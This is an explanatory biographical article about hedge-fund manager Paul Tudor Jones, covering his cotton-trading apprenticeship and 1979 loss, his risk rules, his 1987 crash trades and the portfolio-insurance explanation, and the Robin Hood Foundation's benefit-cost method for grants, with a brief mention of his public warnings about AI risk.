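# Paul Tudor Jones: from cotton trader to public voice on AI risk

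## From the University of Virginia to the cotton pit and his own firm

Paul Tudor Jones (born 1954) is an American hedge-fund manager who learned to trade in the cotton market, founded Tudor Investment Corporation in 1980 and became famous for profiting from the 1987 stock market crash. Since May 2025 he has warned on television and in print that AI could kill a large part of humanity, and he was still pressing for regulation in April 2026, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *Paul Tudor Jones on AI Risk, Market Bubbles*.

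A hedge fund is a private investment fund for wealthy clients and institutions. It can borrow money, bet on falling prices and trade almost any asset. Jones came to hedge funds from the futures pits, the crowded rings on an exchange floor where brokers shouted orders at one another. He traces his ideas about risk to one bad trade there.

Jones grew up in Memphis, in a family that owned a newspaper, and wrote for the paper under the name Paul Eagle to pay for college. He studied economics at the University of Virginia from 1972 to 1976. He has given at least three explanations for his interest in trading, which may all be true. In an interview with Ramin (2000), *Rare Interview With Paul Tudor Jones II*, he credited the energy of a commodities exchange floor he had visited in New York. He mentioned an article about the speculator Richard Dennis to Jack Schwager in *Paul Tudor Jones* (1989),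 a chapter of Schwager's interview book *Market Wizards*. In CEO Interviews' transcript of *Trader The Documentary Paul Tudor Jones* (1987), he credited a college friend and backgammon partner who promised him a better game over barbecued ribs.

Jones got a job through Billy Dunavant, a relative he calls his uncle, who was one of the world's largest cotton merchants. Dunavant bought and sold actual bales, but Jones wanted to speculate, so Dunavant referred him to Eli Tullis, a cotton speculator in New Orleans. Jones clerked for about six months on the floor of the New York Cotton Exchange, then went to New Orleans to work in Tullis's office.

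Tullis traded 3,000 contracts at a time in a market with only 30,000 outstanding, a scale Jones still marveled at a decade later. Because Tullis used his own floor broker, everybody knew his position. A trader with a position that large can't exit whenever he likes, and the main technical lesson Jones took from Tullis was how to get out. Traders leave stop orders, standing instructions to buy or sell once the price touches a set level, and many of these sit just past old highs and lows. Jones learned to sell half of a big position before the price reached an old high and the rest beyond it, where other people's stop orders would trigger buying. Tullis also taught him to set a time limit on a trade. If a market doesn't fall when Jones thinks it should, he will often get out even if he has lost nothing.

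Jones's apprenticeship ended one Friday in June 1978, when he came to work after a night out and fell asleep at the phone he used to relay cotton prices from New York. Tullis woke him with a ruler under the chin and fired him, as Jones told a class of ninth-graders in *Paul Tudor Jones Failure Speech* (2009). A friend found him a job back on the New York floor, and he became a broker at E.F. Hutton. According to Schwager, he grossed over $1 million in commissions in his second year.

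### How a cotton future works, and how it can trap its holder

A futures contract is an exchange-traded agreement to buy or sell a fixed amount of something at a set price on a later date. The New York cotton contract covers 50,000 pounds and is priced in cents per pound, so a one-cent move is worth $500 per contract. Someone who buys at 84 cents (a long position) gains $500 if the price rises to 85 and loses $500 if it falls to 83. Selling (a short position) gains money when the price falls and loses it when the price rises.

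At 84 cents a pound, a cotton contract is worth $42,000, but the trader deposits only a small fraction of that, called margin. If the margin were $2,000, for example, a four-cent rise would double the trader's money, while a fall of the same size, less than 5 percent of the price, would wipe out the deposit. The broker would ask for more cash well before that.

A trader who is long 400 contracts controls 20 million pounds of cotton, worth $16.8 million, and makes or loses $200,000 on every cent.

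Exchanges also cap how far some prices may move in a day. For the first fifteen years of Jones's career the cotton limit was two cents, as he recalled in a 2010 speech reproduced in A Letter Day's *Letter #60*. On 400 contracts, a limit move against the holder costs $400,000. Suppose cotton closed at 82 cents yesterday and this morning's news makes it worth 78. Nobody will pay 80, the lowest price allowed today, so trading stops and the market "locks" limit-down. A stop order doesn't help, because it also needs a buyer. The holder has to wait until the next day, when the lowest permitted price drops to 78, and by then the position has lost $800,000.

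Jones first saw a locked market in the cotton pit one Monday in the summer of 1976. Wet weather in the southern cotton belt had pushed the price up past the limit. Brokers shouted their bids at the opening bell, but nothing traded, and most of them spent the rest of the day drinking martinis. Jones told the story in praise of limits, which he thinks give people time to find out whether the news is true. He wanted some form of limit on every instrument that trades on an exchange, even though the cotton limit once helped to ruin him, or nearly did.

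### The 1979 loss

In 1979 Jones was a broker with many speculative accounts, and he was long about 400 contracts of July cotton. The price had been moving between 82 and 86 cents, and he bought each time it fell to the low end. One day it broke to new lows, triggered the stop orders there and bounced 30 or 40 points (a point is a hundredth of a cent). Jones, who had already bought another 100 contracts that day, took the bounce as the start of a rally. Standing outside the ring, he told his floor broker to bid 82.90 for 100 more, a very big order at the time. He described it to Schwager as an act of bravado.

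A broker for the commodities firm Refco came running across the pit shouting "Sold!"

Jones understood at once that Refco had good reason to deliver cotton against the July contract. It owned most of the certificated stock, the cotton that a seller could deliver, and July cotton was trading about four cents above October cotton. Those deliveries would add supply and could prevent the rally he was waiting for. He also had in mind a chart reader's rule of thumb that a price leaving a four-cent range will move about another four cents, which implied a fall from 82 cents to about 78.

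He now held about 600 contracts, so each one-cent fall in the price would cost him $300,000. He walked out, got a drink of water and told his broker to sell as much as he could. Within sixty seconds the market had fallen by the daily limit, and he had sold 220. The next morning cotton opened a full cent lower, and he sold about 150 more before it hit the limit again, leaving him with about 230. He eventually sold some contracts as much as four cents below the price at which he first knew he was wrong. If he sold all of the last 230 at that price, waiting cost him $460,000 on those alone.

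Jones told Schwager that the accounts lost roughly 60 to 70 percent of their equity on a single trade. He blamed the size of the trade more than the forecast. Four cents is about a 5 percent move in the price of cotton, and an account loses two-thirds of its value on that only if it holds far too many contracts. He thought his longer-standing clients had roughly tripled their money over three years. If that was before the trade, a $10,000 account that had grown to $30,000 fell back to about $10,500.

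Jones nearly quit. He remembered asking himself, "Mr. Stupid, why risk everything on one trade?" The account is his own, given almost a decade later, after he had become very rich, and it resembles a conversion story. But the contract counts and prices in it are consistent with one another.

### The rules that followed

Jones puts defense first because the gain needed to recover from a loss grows faster than the loss itself. An account that is down 10 percent needs a gain of 11 percent to recover, while one that is down 65 percent needs 186 percent. Jones told Schwager that he assumes every day that every position he holds is wrong, and that he knows beforehand where he will get out. He doesn't treat earlier profits as a cushion. If he sold stock index futures at 264 and they closed last night at 257, he thinks of himself as having sold at 257. He would count a rally back to 264 as a seven-point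 loss, even though the trade as a whole would break even.

He cuts losing positions and never adds to them. He trades smaller when he is trading badly, so that his bets are smallest when his judgment is worst. He also limits his losses each month. When Schwager interviewed him, he was down about 6.5 percent for the month and would stop if he lost another 3.5 percent, because he never wanted a double-digit loss in any month.

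Then there is the choice of trades. Jones looks for a possible gain that is several times the possible loss, and Macro Ops' *Paul Tudor Jones' Trading Strategy Explained* quotes him putting the ratio at five to one: he risks one dollar to make five. Let *p* be the share of such trades that win. The average result per dollar risked is

5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 1,

which is zero when *p* is one-sixth. Out of six trades, five lose a dollar each and one makes five dollars, and the trader is even. Jones's own figure in that quotation is a hit rate of 20 percent, which is slightly better than even: four losses and one win leave a dollar over.

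This also explains how Jones can try to buy at the bottom of a market and sell at the top, which most traders consider a good way to go broke. He looks clairvoyant partly because, as Schwager suggested and Jones agreed, "Jones buys bonds just above the low" makes a better story than "Jones buys bonds just above the low on his fifth try". The four failed tries lose him little money if he abandons each one quickly.

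By this test the cotton trade was a poor bet from the start. Jones had pictured July cotton going to 89 cents. A contract bought at 82.90 would gain 6.1 cents at that price and lose 4.9 cents if the price went to 78, so he needed to be right about 45 percent of the time to break even. He told Schwager he had thought about what he could make on 400 contracts, not what he could lose.

The calculation assumes that a trader who risks a dollar can lose only a dollar, an assumption that failed in 1979. If a locked market turns a planned loss of one dollar into a loss of two, the share of winning trades needed to break even rises from one in six to two in seven. Smaller positions are the only real protection against that.

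Schwager credits Jones with only one losing month in three and a half years as a floor trader, but his rules evidently still left room for some very bad days. The narrator of *Trader* mentions a single day in September 1986 that wiped out six months of work, and Jones told Ramin that when he was younger he used much more leverage and had larger and more frequent losses.

### Tudor Investment Corporation

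Jones gave up brokerage in 1980 because he had come to think it was a gross conflict of interest for brokers to collect commissions whether their clients won or lost. That year he formed Tudor Investment Corporation and began trading on the cotton floor as a "local", a trader who deals for himself. He made excellent money but was bored working alone, because he had always liked teams. Harvard Business School accepted him, but he told Ramin that he had already packed when he decided the school could teach him nothing about what he was doing.

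Jones says newspaper writing is more useful training for a trader than business school, and according to AdvisorAnalyst, he has told an investments class at the University of Virginia so every semester for more than forty years. A news story puts the conclusion first and ranks the other facts beneath it. A trader watching dozens of variables has to rank them the same way, and rank them again when their importance changes. Roberts (2015) reports in *Here's what a billionaire hedge fund manager wants his staff to learn* that at his own firm, Jones tears up memos written in magazine style and makes the people who wrote them take an online newspaper-writing course. His comparison is a little one-sided, since he wrote for a newspaper but never went to business school.

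The fund came a few years after the company. Jones told Ramin that in 1983 "we started with $300,000", while Schwager dates the Tudor Futures Fund to September 1984, with $1.5 million. The two accounts may refer to different pools of money.

One early backer was Commodities Corporation, a trading firm in Princeton, New Jersey, whose history Lux (2003) tells in *What becomes a legend*. Helmut Weymar, an economist who wrote his MIT doctorate on the cocoa market, founded it in 1969 to bring academic rigor to commodities trading. Soon afterward, a short position in corn cost the firm 65 percent of its starting capital, almost exactly the share that Jones's accounts lost in cotton. Weymar came to see such a loss as useful experience, and told Lux that the dangerous traders are those who "have gotten big without getting creamed."

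Commodities Corporation probably backed Jones around the time he was starting his fund, not when he set up in 1980, as is usually said. Lux writes that the firm had never put money with outside managers before 1983. The usual figure of $30,000 is plausible, because Roch Hillenbrand, a former president of the firm, told Lux that it gave that much to anyone who looked promising, with $50,000 to follow if the results were really good. As a condition, the firm kept its money in separate accounts, where it could watch every position and sell out at a moment's notice.

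Jones used other people's money to move well beyond cotton into global macro, a style of trading that bets on currencies, interest rates, commodities and stock indexes based on a view of whole economies. This was a fairly small step, because a future on oil or Treasury bonds works like a future on cotton, with a different unit and a different price per tick. Jones told Ramin that he traded pork bellies and Yahoo shares the same way, by learning the facts that drive each market and then laying the price charts over them. In one scene in *Trader*, he sells oil futures equal to about four tankers on word that OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, is close to agreeing on a production cut. He reasons that thirteen countries will not agree to anything, and news soon comes that two of the biggest producers have refused.

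The firm in that film has 22 employees and manages $125 million for about 300 clients. Jones, at 32, is the oldest person in the office. He already tells the filmmakers he expects the stock market to crash.

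## The 1987 crash and the record that followed

On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the worst day of the 1929 crash, it had fallen 12.8 percent. These figures come from the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan created to investigate the 1987 crash. Its report is known as the Brady report, after the task force's chairman, Nicholas Brady.

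The decline had begun the Wednesday before, on fairly ordinary bad news. The US trade deficit for August was about $1.5 billion larger than markets expected, long-term interest rates rose above 10 percent, and members of Congress filed a bill to end tax breaks for corporate takeovers. By Friday's close the Dow had lost about 10 percent. Such news can explain a loss of that size, but it doesn't easily explain Monday's, which was twice as large.

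### How portfolio insurance fed the fall

In 1987 a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, was worth $500 times the index, or $140,000 when the index stood at 280. To protect against a fall in the market, an investor can sell these contracts instead of selling hundreds of stocks. If the market drops, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the stocks.

Portfolio insurance made this automatic. A pension fund kept its shares, and its manager used a computer model to calculate how many index futures to sell as prices fell. According to Fortune's *The Great Crash* (1987), the assets protected this way grew from about $15 billion to perhaps $60 billion in two years. The task force put them at $60 billion to $90 billion. It also thought the strategy had helped push stocks up before the crash, because pension funds that felt insured bought more of them.

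Under the typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 percent of its stocks after a 10 percent fall. One fund can do that without much trouble, but with $60 billion of stocks insured, the insurers needed to sell at least $12 billion by Friday's close. They had sold less than $4 billion, so they started Monday morning about $8 billion behind, whatever the news. Over the weekend, one adviser told its client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks.

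The selling fed on itself in a loop:

1. Insurers sold index futures, which pushed the futures price below the value of the stocks in the index.
2. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between the two prices, bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks.
3. Stock prices fell.
4. The lower prices made the models call for more futures sales.

A rough calculation shows when such a loop becomes dangerous. Suppose the models call for sales of 2 percent of insured assets for every 1 percent fall in the market, which is $1.2 billion on $60 billion. Let *k* be the percentage by which $1 billion of selling lowers the market. A 1 percent fall then causes a further fall of 1.2*k* percent, which causes another, and the total is

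1 + 1.2*k* + (1.2*k*)² + … = 1 / (1 − 1.2*k*).

If *k* is 0.1, the original 1 percent grows to 1.14 percent. If *k* is 0.5, it grows to 2.5 percent, and at about 0.83 the sum has no limit. Real models were not this simple, and at some price other investors do buy. But *k* rises as buyers leave the market, as they were doing on October 19.

Many stocks didn't open for the first hour that Monday because sell orders so far outnumbered buy orders. A rally around 11 a.m. lasted less than an hour. Some portfolio insurers then gave up on the disorderly futures market and sold shares directly. According to Financial History (2018), Wells Fargo sold almost $1.1 billion of stock from General Motors' pension fund in thirteen blocks. By about 2 p.m. the stock exchange's automated order system had fallen so far behind that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. With fewer arbitrageurs linking the two markets,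 futures dropped to 20 index points below stocks. That made stocks look expensive and frightened off buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. S&P 500 futures finished the day down 29 percent.

Not everyone accepted this explanation. The CFTC (1988), the federal regulator of futures markets, argued that such a cascade describes at most a brief technical adjustment, which resulted from investors' lower opinion of stocks rather than causing it. Ruder (1988), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported that his staff had found no single factor responsible. Nineteen of 23 major stock markets lost more than 20 percent that October, although most of them had little or no portfolio insurance. The loop probably explains the speed of the American crash better than its size. Jones has a good case but overstates it when he says, as quoted by AdvisorAnalyst,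 that "1987 was 100% portfolio insurance".

### The 1929 chart

Peter Borish, Tudor's head of research, was in his twenties and had come from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He laid a chart of stock prices in the 1980s over one of the 1920s and recalled in Bloomberg's *Druckenmiller, Tudor Jones, Michael Lewis Remember Black Monday* (2017) that the two looked almost identical. Jones ended a note to investors on September 24, 1987, with "caveat emptor" (buyer beware).

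The best-known doubts about the chart come from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's history of hedge funds, *More Money Than God* (2010). Borish admitted to massaging the data to make the lines fit. He also expected the crash in the spring of 1988, about half a year after it happened, and Mallaby concludes that Jones would have been wiped out if he had really followed this advice. That may go too far, since Jones gets out of losing positions quickly, but he might not have been able to in a market like that Monday's.

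Borish remembers it differently. He told Bloomberg that by the week before the crash his model pointed to that Monday. Both accounts could be true if he revised the date as prices came in, but that would show how weak the method is. Anyone who overlays two price charts chooses where each line starts and how far to stretch it in each direction. Some choice will nearly always make two long rises match, and sliding one line a few months along moves the predicted crash by the same amount. Jones later took even more freedom, stretching time by a factor of five. In June 2008 he sent colleagues an alarmed email comparing that year's weekly S&P 500 with the daily Dow of 1987, according to a passage from Mallaby's book quoted on the finance blog The Irrelevant Investor.

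The comparison with 1929 was also public, and many people who had seen it made no money from it. The *Atlantic Monthly* ran a story called "The 1929 Parallel", and the *Wall Street Journal* printed its own overlay on the morning of the crash.

Jones told Bloomberg that he felt guilty about his success because he thought the country was heading into another Great Depression. But the S&P 500 was back at its old peak by July 1989, whereas the Dow had taken a quarter of a century to recover from the 1929 crash.

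### What Jones held, and what it earned

Jones went into Monday short the stock market, presumably through S&P 500 futures, one of his main markets. Over the weekend US Treasury Secretary James Baker had threatened to let the dollar fall, and Jones took this to mean stocks would plunge at the open. Borish remembers him adding to the position that morning. A contract sold at 280 on Friday and held until Monday's close gained about $40,000.

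Holding on was hard because stocks had already fallen about 10 percent in three days, and a sensible trader might well have expected a bounce. Stanley Druckenmiller, one of the best investors of that generation, expected one and bought on Friday. He changed his mind over the weekend and sold during a brief rally on Monday morning. Jones had decided beforehand that the market would close at its low for the day, and he stayed short. He remembers thinking about how "cornered" the portfolio insurers were.

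At the close he made a second bet, on bonds. Bond prices rise when interest rates fall, and Jones expected the Federal Reserve to respond to the crash by lowering them. Borish thought frightened investors would also buy government bonds because they were the easiest thing to trade. He also worried about whether other firms could pay, and liked bond futures because in the worst case Tudor could take delivery of the actual bonds.

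The Fed promised on Tuesday morning to supply the financial system with cash, and interest rates dropped sharply. Treasury futures could rise no more than three points a day, or $3,000 a contract, even if the bonds themselves rose by more. Traders who were short were stuck in a locked market. Jones, who was long, had been stuck in much the same way in cotton in 1979.

Schwager, in *Paul Tudor Jones*, gives the Tudor Futures Fund's return for October 1987 as 62 percent. The usual figure for the whole year is 200 percent. If both are right and refer to the same fund, the other eleven months together returned about 85 percent, so 1987 would have been an excellent year even without the crash. Schwager also credits Jones with five triple-digit years in a row, counting 1986, when the return was 99.2 percent. Those returns can't all belong to this fund, because five doublings would turn $1,000 into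 about $32,000, and he reports that $1,000 invested at the fund's start in September 1984 had become $17,482 by the end of October 1988.

None of these accounts divides the October profit between stocks and bonds. A short stock position equal to the fund's entire capital would have made 29 percent on Monday, so Jones needed either a position about twice that size, which futures margins easily allow, or substantial profits from bonds and from his trades on other days.

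### How much the chart had to do with it

Jones's explanations have varied. In the 2000 interview with Ramin, which Hedge Fund Alpha reproduces, he called the crash his most profitable trade in percentage terms and attributed it to a "derivatives accident waiting to happen", meaning portfolio insurance. In another interview, on the trading website TurtleTrader, he credited the 200-day moving average, the average closing price over the past 200 trading days. He treats a price below that average as a signal to get out, and he said he held no position at the very top. Mallaby reports that Jones also still credits Borish's chart.

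The chart may well have persuaded Jones that a crash was possible when most investors were thinking about a dip. But he couldn't have used it to pick which day to be short, and it gave him no reason to buy bonds. Portfolio insurance was a much better reason to stay short on Monday, because the insurers had to sell, the amount could be roughly estimated, and they were behind on their selling. Stocks might have bounced by a few percent if that selling had fizzled out, but they could have fallen much further if it continued, and Jones looks for lopsided bets like that.

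The task force found that other traders had seen the same thing. Hedge funds and other aggressive institutions could work out what the insurers would have to sell, and they sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices, which made the crash worse. The report doesn't say whether Tudor was one of them, although Jones's description of his own trade fits that pattern. Tudor was among the firms that provided staff or other help to the inquiry free of charge, and the inquiry's list of professional staff includes Peter Borish.

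So the insurance trade probably earned most of the money, followed by the bond trade and then, some way behind, the chart. Hindsight may have distorted that ranking, because Jones described the insurers' forced selling in 2000, 2017 and 2026, long after the Brady report had made it the standard explanation, while the chart was certainly on his wall before the crash.

### *Trader* and the making of a reputation

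A film crew recorded the chart on the wall while shooting the documentary *Trader*, before October 1987. Perry writes in *Eagle* that public television broadcast the film that November, with the chart visible behind Jones as he shouts orders in a pair of lucky sneakers once owned by Bruce Willis. Viewers therefore saw the forecast about a month after it had come true. The timing was unusually lucky, because if stocks had held up until the spring, the same footage would have shown an excitable young man with a doctored chart.

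The forecast was also much less useful than it looks on film. Perry dates one scene to December 1986, when the Dow ended the month at 1,896. It climbed to 2,722 the following August and closed at 1,738 on Black Monday. Jones made money because he waited, whereas someone who had sold short at the end of that December would have sat through a 44 percent rise before gaining 8 percent.

Jones doesn't seem to have enjoyed the fame much. TurtleTrader has a copy of the film but doesn't post it because Jones doesn't want it public. When Schwager interviewed him in 1988, Jones was worried that Congress might look for people to blame, and a call from a senior government official about his trading had rattled him. He was also betting on another sharp fall in stocks. That position lost more than $1 million in the last minutes of trading on the day of Schwager's first visit, and two weeks later Jones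 was bullish.

### From Tokyo in 1990 to the firm today

His next big trade was in Japan, where the Nikkei 225, the main stock index, lost two-fifths of its value in 1990. According to the passages from Mallaby on The Irrelevant Investor, Jones was heavily short as the fall began, switched to a small long position in the spring because he expected a weak rally, and made money on the rally too. His firm returned about 87 percent that year.

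In the mid-1990s Jones returned a third of his investors' capital because he found it hard to move so much money in and out of markets. In 1996 Tudor agreed to pay $800,000 in SEC fines over trades in 1994 that broke a rule against selling borrowed stock while its price was falling.

Jones missed the most famous trade of the next crisis, the bet against mortgages. The Reformed Broker's *Tudor Can't Forgive Himself* (2009) quotes him saying that it still rankled. Tudor had deliberately avoided mortgages because he thought they paid too little for their tail risk (the risk of an unlikely but extremely damaging event), so it didn't know the market well enough to bet against it in 2007. He was right to be bearish on stocks in 2008, but Tudor also held loans to emerging markets that nobody would buy at any price after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed that September. A reader's notes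 on Mallaby's book, *trend following (more money than god)* (2022), record Jones saying he finally understood that traders had lost everything in 1929 because they "had things that they couldn't get out of". It's surprising that he learned this so late, given what had happened to him in cotton.

Tudor's returns were weaker in the 2010s, averaging about 5 percent a year from 2010 to 2012. In 2016 clients withdrew more than $1 billion, and the firm cut its fees and laid off about 15 percent of its staff.

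Tudor's current size depends on whether assets bought with borrowed money are counted. Bloomberg Law's *Paul Tudor Jones Fears AI Job Losses Will Worsen Social Division* (2025) called it a $16 billion hedge fund. The 2026 figure of $106 billion comes from Form ADV, which investment advisers file with the SEC. Firms must report gross assets on that form, without subtracting debt. A fund that puts up $1 and borrows $9 to hold $10 of Treasury bonds reports $10. The smaller number is probably much closer to what Tudor's investors have at stake.

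In April 2026 Jones said that his offshore fund had had a correlation of −0.12 with the S&P 500 over forty years. Correlation runs from −1, when two things always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. Squaring −0.12 gives 0.014, so the stock market's movements account for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in the fund's returns. That is valuable to a client who already owns stocks, because the fund's bad months are not especially likely to coincide with the market's.

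The correlation doesn't measure whether the returns were good. If every month's return had been one percentage point lower for forty years, the client would have ended up far poorer, but the correlation would be the same. AdvisorAnalyst describes the figure as "100% alpha, zero beta". A correlation this small does suggest a low beta, which is a fund's sensitivity to the market. But it can't show alpha, which is the return that market exposure doesn't explain.

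A good part of the −0.12 may also come from the crash itself. Suppose Jones calculated it from 480 monthly returns, and the offshore fund made the same 62 percent in October 1987 as the Tudor Futures Fund, while the S&P 500 lost about 22 percent. Suppose too that both average about 1 percent a month, with standard deviations of 5 points for the fund and 4.5 for the index. These are guesses, but plausible ones. That single month then contributes

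(61 × −23) / (480 × 5 × 4.5) ≈ −0.13,

and the other 479 months together come to roughly zero.

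## The Robin Hood Foundation and JUST Capital

Jones traces the Robin Hood Foundation, a charity that fights poverty in New York City, to the 1987 crash and the depression he feared would follow. The depression never came, but many people in the city were poor anyway. Robin Hood (2026) dates the idea to a Chinese meal that five people shared in 1988. The founders were Jones, his colleague Peter Borish, the hedge-fund manager Glenn Dubin, David Saltzman and Maurice Chessa.

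Jones had already started one charitable project in 1986, when he promised college scholarships to a sixth-grade class in Bedford-Stuyvesant, a poor part of Brooklyn, if the students finished high school. He hoped 90 percent would, but only about a third did, and he later said he had vastly underestimated their academic and social difficulties. The class needed more than six years to reach graduation, so the project's failure can't have inspired Robin Hood, but it may well have shaped how Jones thought the foundation should work. In an interview with Goldman Sachs, he said that philanthropists need goals and milestones and have to hold themselves accountable.

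The other founders seem to have felt much the same. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New York Robin Hood in the Big Apple* describes traders who were tired of writing checks and wanted an "activist approach". The foundation was then giving away about $18 million a year.

### Where the money comes from

Robin Hood tells other donors in *Finance and Reporting* that 100 percent of their money goes toward fighting poverty, because its board pays all the administrative costs. This is good marketing, but it doesn't reduce the charity's running costs, and the money board members spend on rent could have funded grants instead.

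Much of the rest comes from the annual benefit, a dinner and concert at a Manhattan convention center. It raised $73 million in May 2026, which will cover more than half of a year's grants, and $72 million the year before, according to Robin Hood (2025). The total can vary a lot from year to year. Inside Philanthropy's *35 Years Later, What's New With NYC Anti-Poverty Giant Robin Hood?* reports $126 million for 2022 and a little over $77 million for 2021, and explains that one year's fundraising sets the next year's grants. Many of the donors work in finance, so a financial crisis could reduce their giving just as it put other New Yorkers out of work.

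In 2026 the foundation started raising a $1 billion endowment to protect itself from these swings. The family of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos gave $100 million for early childhood programs. *The Bezos family just donated $100 million* (Angelo, 2026) called this a rare case of cooperation between a Wall Street charity and Zohran Mamdani, the city's democratic socialist mayor, who had campaigned on child care. Robin Hood says it has reached 70 percent of its goal, although that includes legacy commitments, some of which may not arrive for decades. If the full endowment paid out 5 percent a year, it would supply $50 million, about a third of current grants.

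Those grants came to $140 million in 2025, bringing the total since 1988 to about $3 billion. Robin Hood's *2025 Impact Report* counts 515 grants to 295 organizations and calls 2025 the foundation's biggest year apart from those with emergency relief campaigns. But Robin Hood granted $137 million in 2008, and consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the 2025 grants were worth about a third less in real terms than those of 2008.

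### What a grant is worth

Around 2005, Robin Hood began to construct a common measure for comparing grants to schools, clinics and soup kitchens, much as a trader can compare cotton with Treasury bonds by their dollar returns. *Measuring Success* (Weinstein, 2009) sets out the method. Michael Weinstein, then the foundation's chief program officer, wanted to calculate a benefit-cost ratio for every grant, defined as the dollar gain to poor people for each dollar Robin Hood spends.

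In one of his examples, a job-training program receives a $200,000 grant from Robin Hood and places 200 people in work. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how much more each trainee earns than he or she would have earned without the training. Here it is $2,500 a year.
2. Estimate what share of the program's successes would disappear if Robin Hood withdrew its grant. Weinstein calls this the Robin Hood factor and sets it at one-fifth, so the foundation takes credit for 40 of the 200 trainees.
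3. Add up the extra earnings over a 30-year career, counting later dollars for less than earlier ones. A dollar a year for 30 years is worth about $18 today.
4. Divide by the grant.

The benefit is

200 × 1/5 × $2,500 × 18 = $1.8 million,

and dividing by $200,000 gives a ratio of 9 to 1.

The first two steps subtract what would have happened anyway, once for the trainee and once for the program. Many charities skip both and report only how many people they placed in jobs. Weinstein's staff had long admired one training group for its placement record, but it ranked near the bottom once they calculated its ratio, because its trainees had good job prospects to begin with.

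Robin Hood calculates the numerator differently for grants that don't raise anyone's pay. It counts a soup kitchen meal at its market value, since the family then has that much more to spend on other things. For clinics, the foundation puts a dollar value on better health, as Weinstein explained in HuffPost's *Robin Hood Foundation*. It doesn't count savings to taxpayers, so if a program keeps former prisoners out of jail, Robin Hood counts their higher earnings but not the money saved on prison cells.

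The ratio depends heavily on its assumptions. The $18 figure fits a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year, the rate Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Calculated Impact* gives for another of the foundation's examples. It also depends on the raise lasting a whole career. If the raise fades out after ten years, the ratio falls from 9 to about 4. If the Robin Hood factor is also one-tenth instead of one-fifth, the ratio is about 2. The ratio is mainly used to rank programs, and at 2 this one might rank far below others, though it would still be worth funding.

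### Grants that failed the test

Robin Hood has dropped grants that looked excellent by ordinary standards. In *The Robin Hood Foundation and “Relentless Monetization”*, Weinstein describes what staff considered the city's best permanent housing for homeless families. In his representative numbers, the foundation spent $300,000 a year to help house 60 families, and none of them returned to the streets. The benefit-cost ratio was still very low because the money paid for the same 60 families every year, whereas a school or training program takes in new people. Staff spent two years looking for a mistake in the calculation before they ended the grant.

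The other case he gives is a choice between two programs that trained women to run daycare businesses at home. The first had a success rate of about 70 percent and raised a successful woman's income from $8,000 a year to $10,000. The second succeeded only 35 percent of the time, but it took in women with criminal records who earned almost nothing, and raised their incomes to about $8,000. The average gains per trainee were

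- 0.70 × $2,000 = $1,400 for the first program, and
- 0.35 × $8,000 = $2,800 for the second.

Robin Hood switched to the second program. That may have been the right decision, but the calculation compares each woman's income after the program with her income before it. Someone with a criminal record may earn nothing one year and find a job the next without any help. If the successful women in the second program would have earned $4,000 on their own, its average gain falls to $1,400 and the two programs tie.

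Such cuts appear to be uncommon. Robin Hood (2025) announced a round of 96 grants in September 2025, of which 84 were renewals, five were new and four were final grants. There is no indication that poor results ended those four.

### Objections, and how Robin Hood answers them

The main objection to the method is that it favors benefits that are easy to price. Weinstein admits this problem. Robin Hood pays for lawyers for poor families, and he doesn't know how much a lawyer is worth to a mother when the city tries to take custody of her child. She may value being heard in court even if she loses. He leaves such benefits out and treats the resulting ratio as too low, which is honest, but the program officer still has to guess how much too low it is.

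He also admits to "a generous sprinkling of assumptions". Some corrections are arbitrary, such as cutting a ratio by 10 or 20 percent because two benefits overlap.

The foundation's best reply is that everyone who gives money away has to make these judgments. A funder who gives $200,000 to a school and nothing to a clinic has already ranked them, and a formula at least lets other people see why. Invest in Results' *Shift to Outcomes* makes this argument and notes that Robin Hood put about 170 of its equations online. Weinstein compares the ratios to SAT scores in college admissions, which inform a decision without settling it. Robin Hood's *Our Approach* still describes the analysis as one factor among several.

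That flexibility can bias the results. When some job-training groups that staff regarded as stars scored near the bottom, staff looked again and found that the formula had ignored later promotions. They corrected it and increased some of the grants. The correction was sensible, but people who check a formula hardest when they dislike the result will tend to end up with results they like. The housing decision is reassuring because staff made the same search and accepted an unfavorable result.

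The 2009 method also ignored risk, a surprising gap for a foundation started by traders. Each ratio was a single number with no range around it. Across hundreds of grants, separate mistakes will partly cancel out, but not a mistake in a shared assumption, such as how long a raise lasts.

The charity evaluator GiveWell, whose staff had worked at a hedge fund, raised a more basic objection in December 2009. In *What we know about Robin Hood (almost nothing)*, GiveWell reported that it had asked many times for evidence that the grants worked and received none, and that a senior Robin Hood staff member had said grantees' results were confidential. GiveWell did get some evaluations from grantees, one set of which tracked students' progress without comparing them with similar students outside the program. GiveWell added that it had little information to go by. A Robin Hood donor replied in the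 comments that an estimate of impact was good enough for a local group serving a few hundred people.

Publishing the equations partly answers this criticism because outsiders can now check the reasoning, but they also need the results that go into the equations. The 2025 report says that programs Robin Hood funds helped 14,000 people find work at an average of $28 an hour, and that students at its charter schools scored nearly 20 points above the city average. By Weinstein's own standard, neither figure measures what the grants achieved, because some of those people would have found work anyway and families who choose charter schools may differ from those who don't. The report also describes one gain in reading proficiency as both "11-point" and "11%". From a starting rate of 40 percent, for example, an 11-point gain would bring proficiency to 51 percent, while an 11% gain would bring it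 to about 44 percent.

The city's poverty rate isn't a fair test either. It reached 26 percent in 2024, the highest since the foundation and Columbia University began tracking it more than a decade ago, according to Robin Hood (2026). But $140 million divided among 2.2 million poor New Yorkers is about $64 each. Robin Hood can probably do more by helping people get public money, and it reports that its partners helped 110,000 households obtain $220 million in benefits in 2025. In January, Robin Hood (2026) announced that it had hired the Urban Institute, a research organization, to estimate the benefits of four new program areas.

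### JUST Capital

In 2013 Jones co-founded JUST Capital (now styled Just Capital), a nonprofit that asks Americans how companies should behave and ranks large companies by the answers. It relies on the public to decide what counts as a benefit, a judgment that economists make at Robin Hood.

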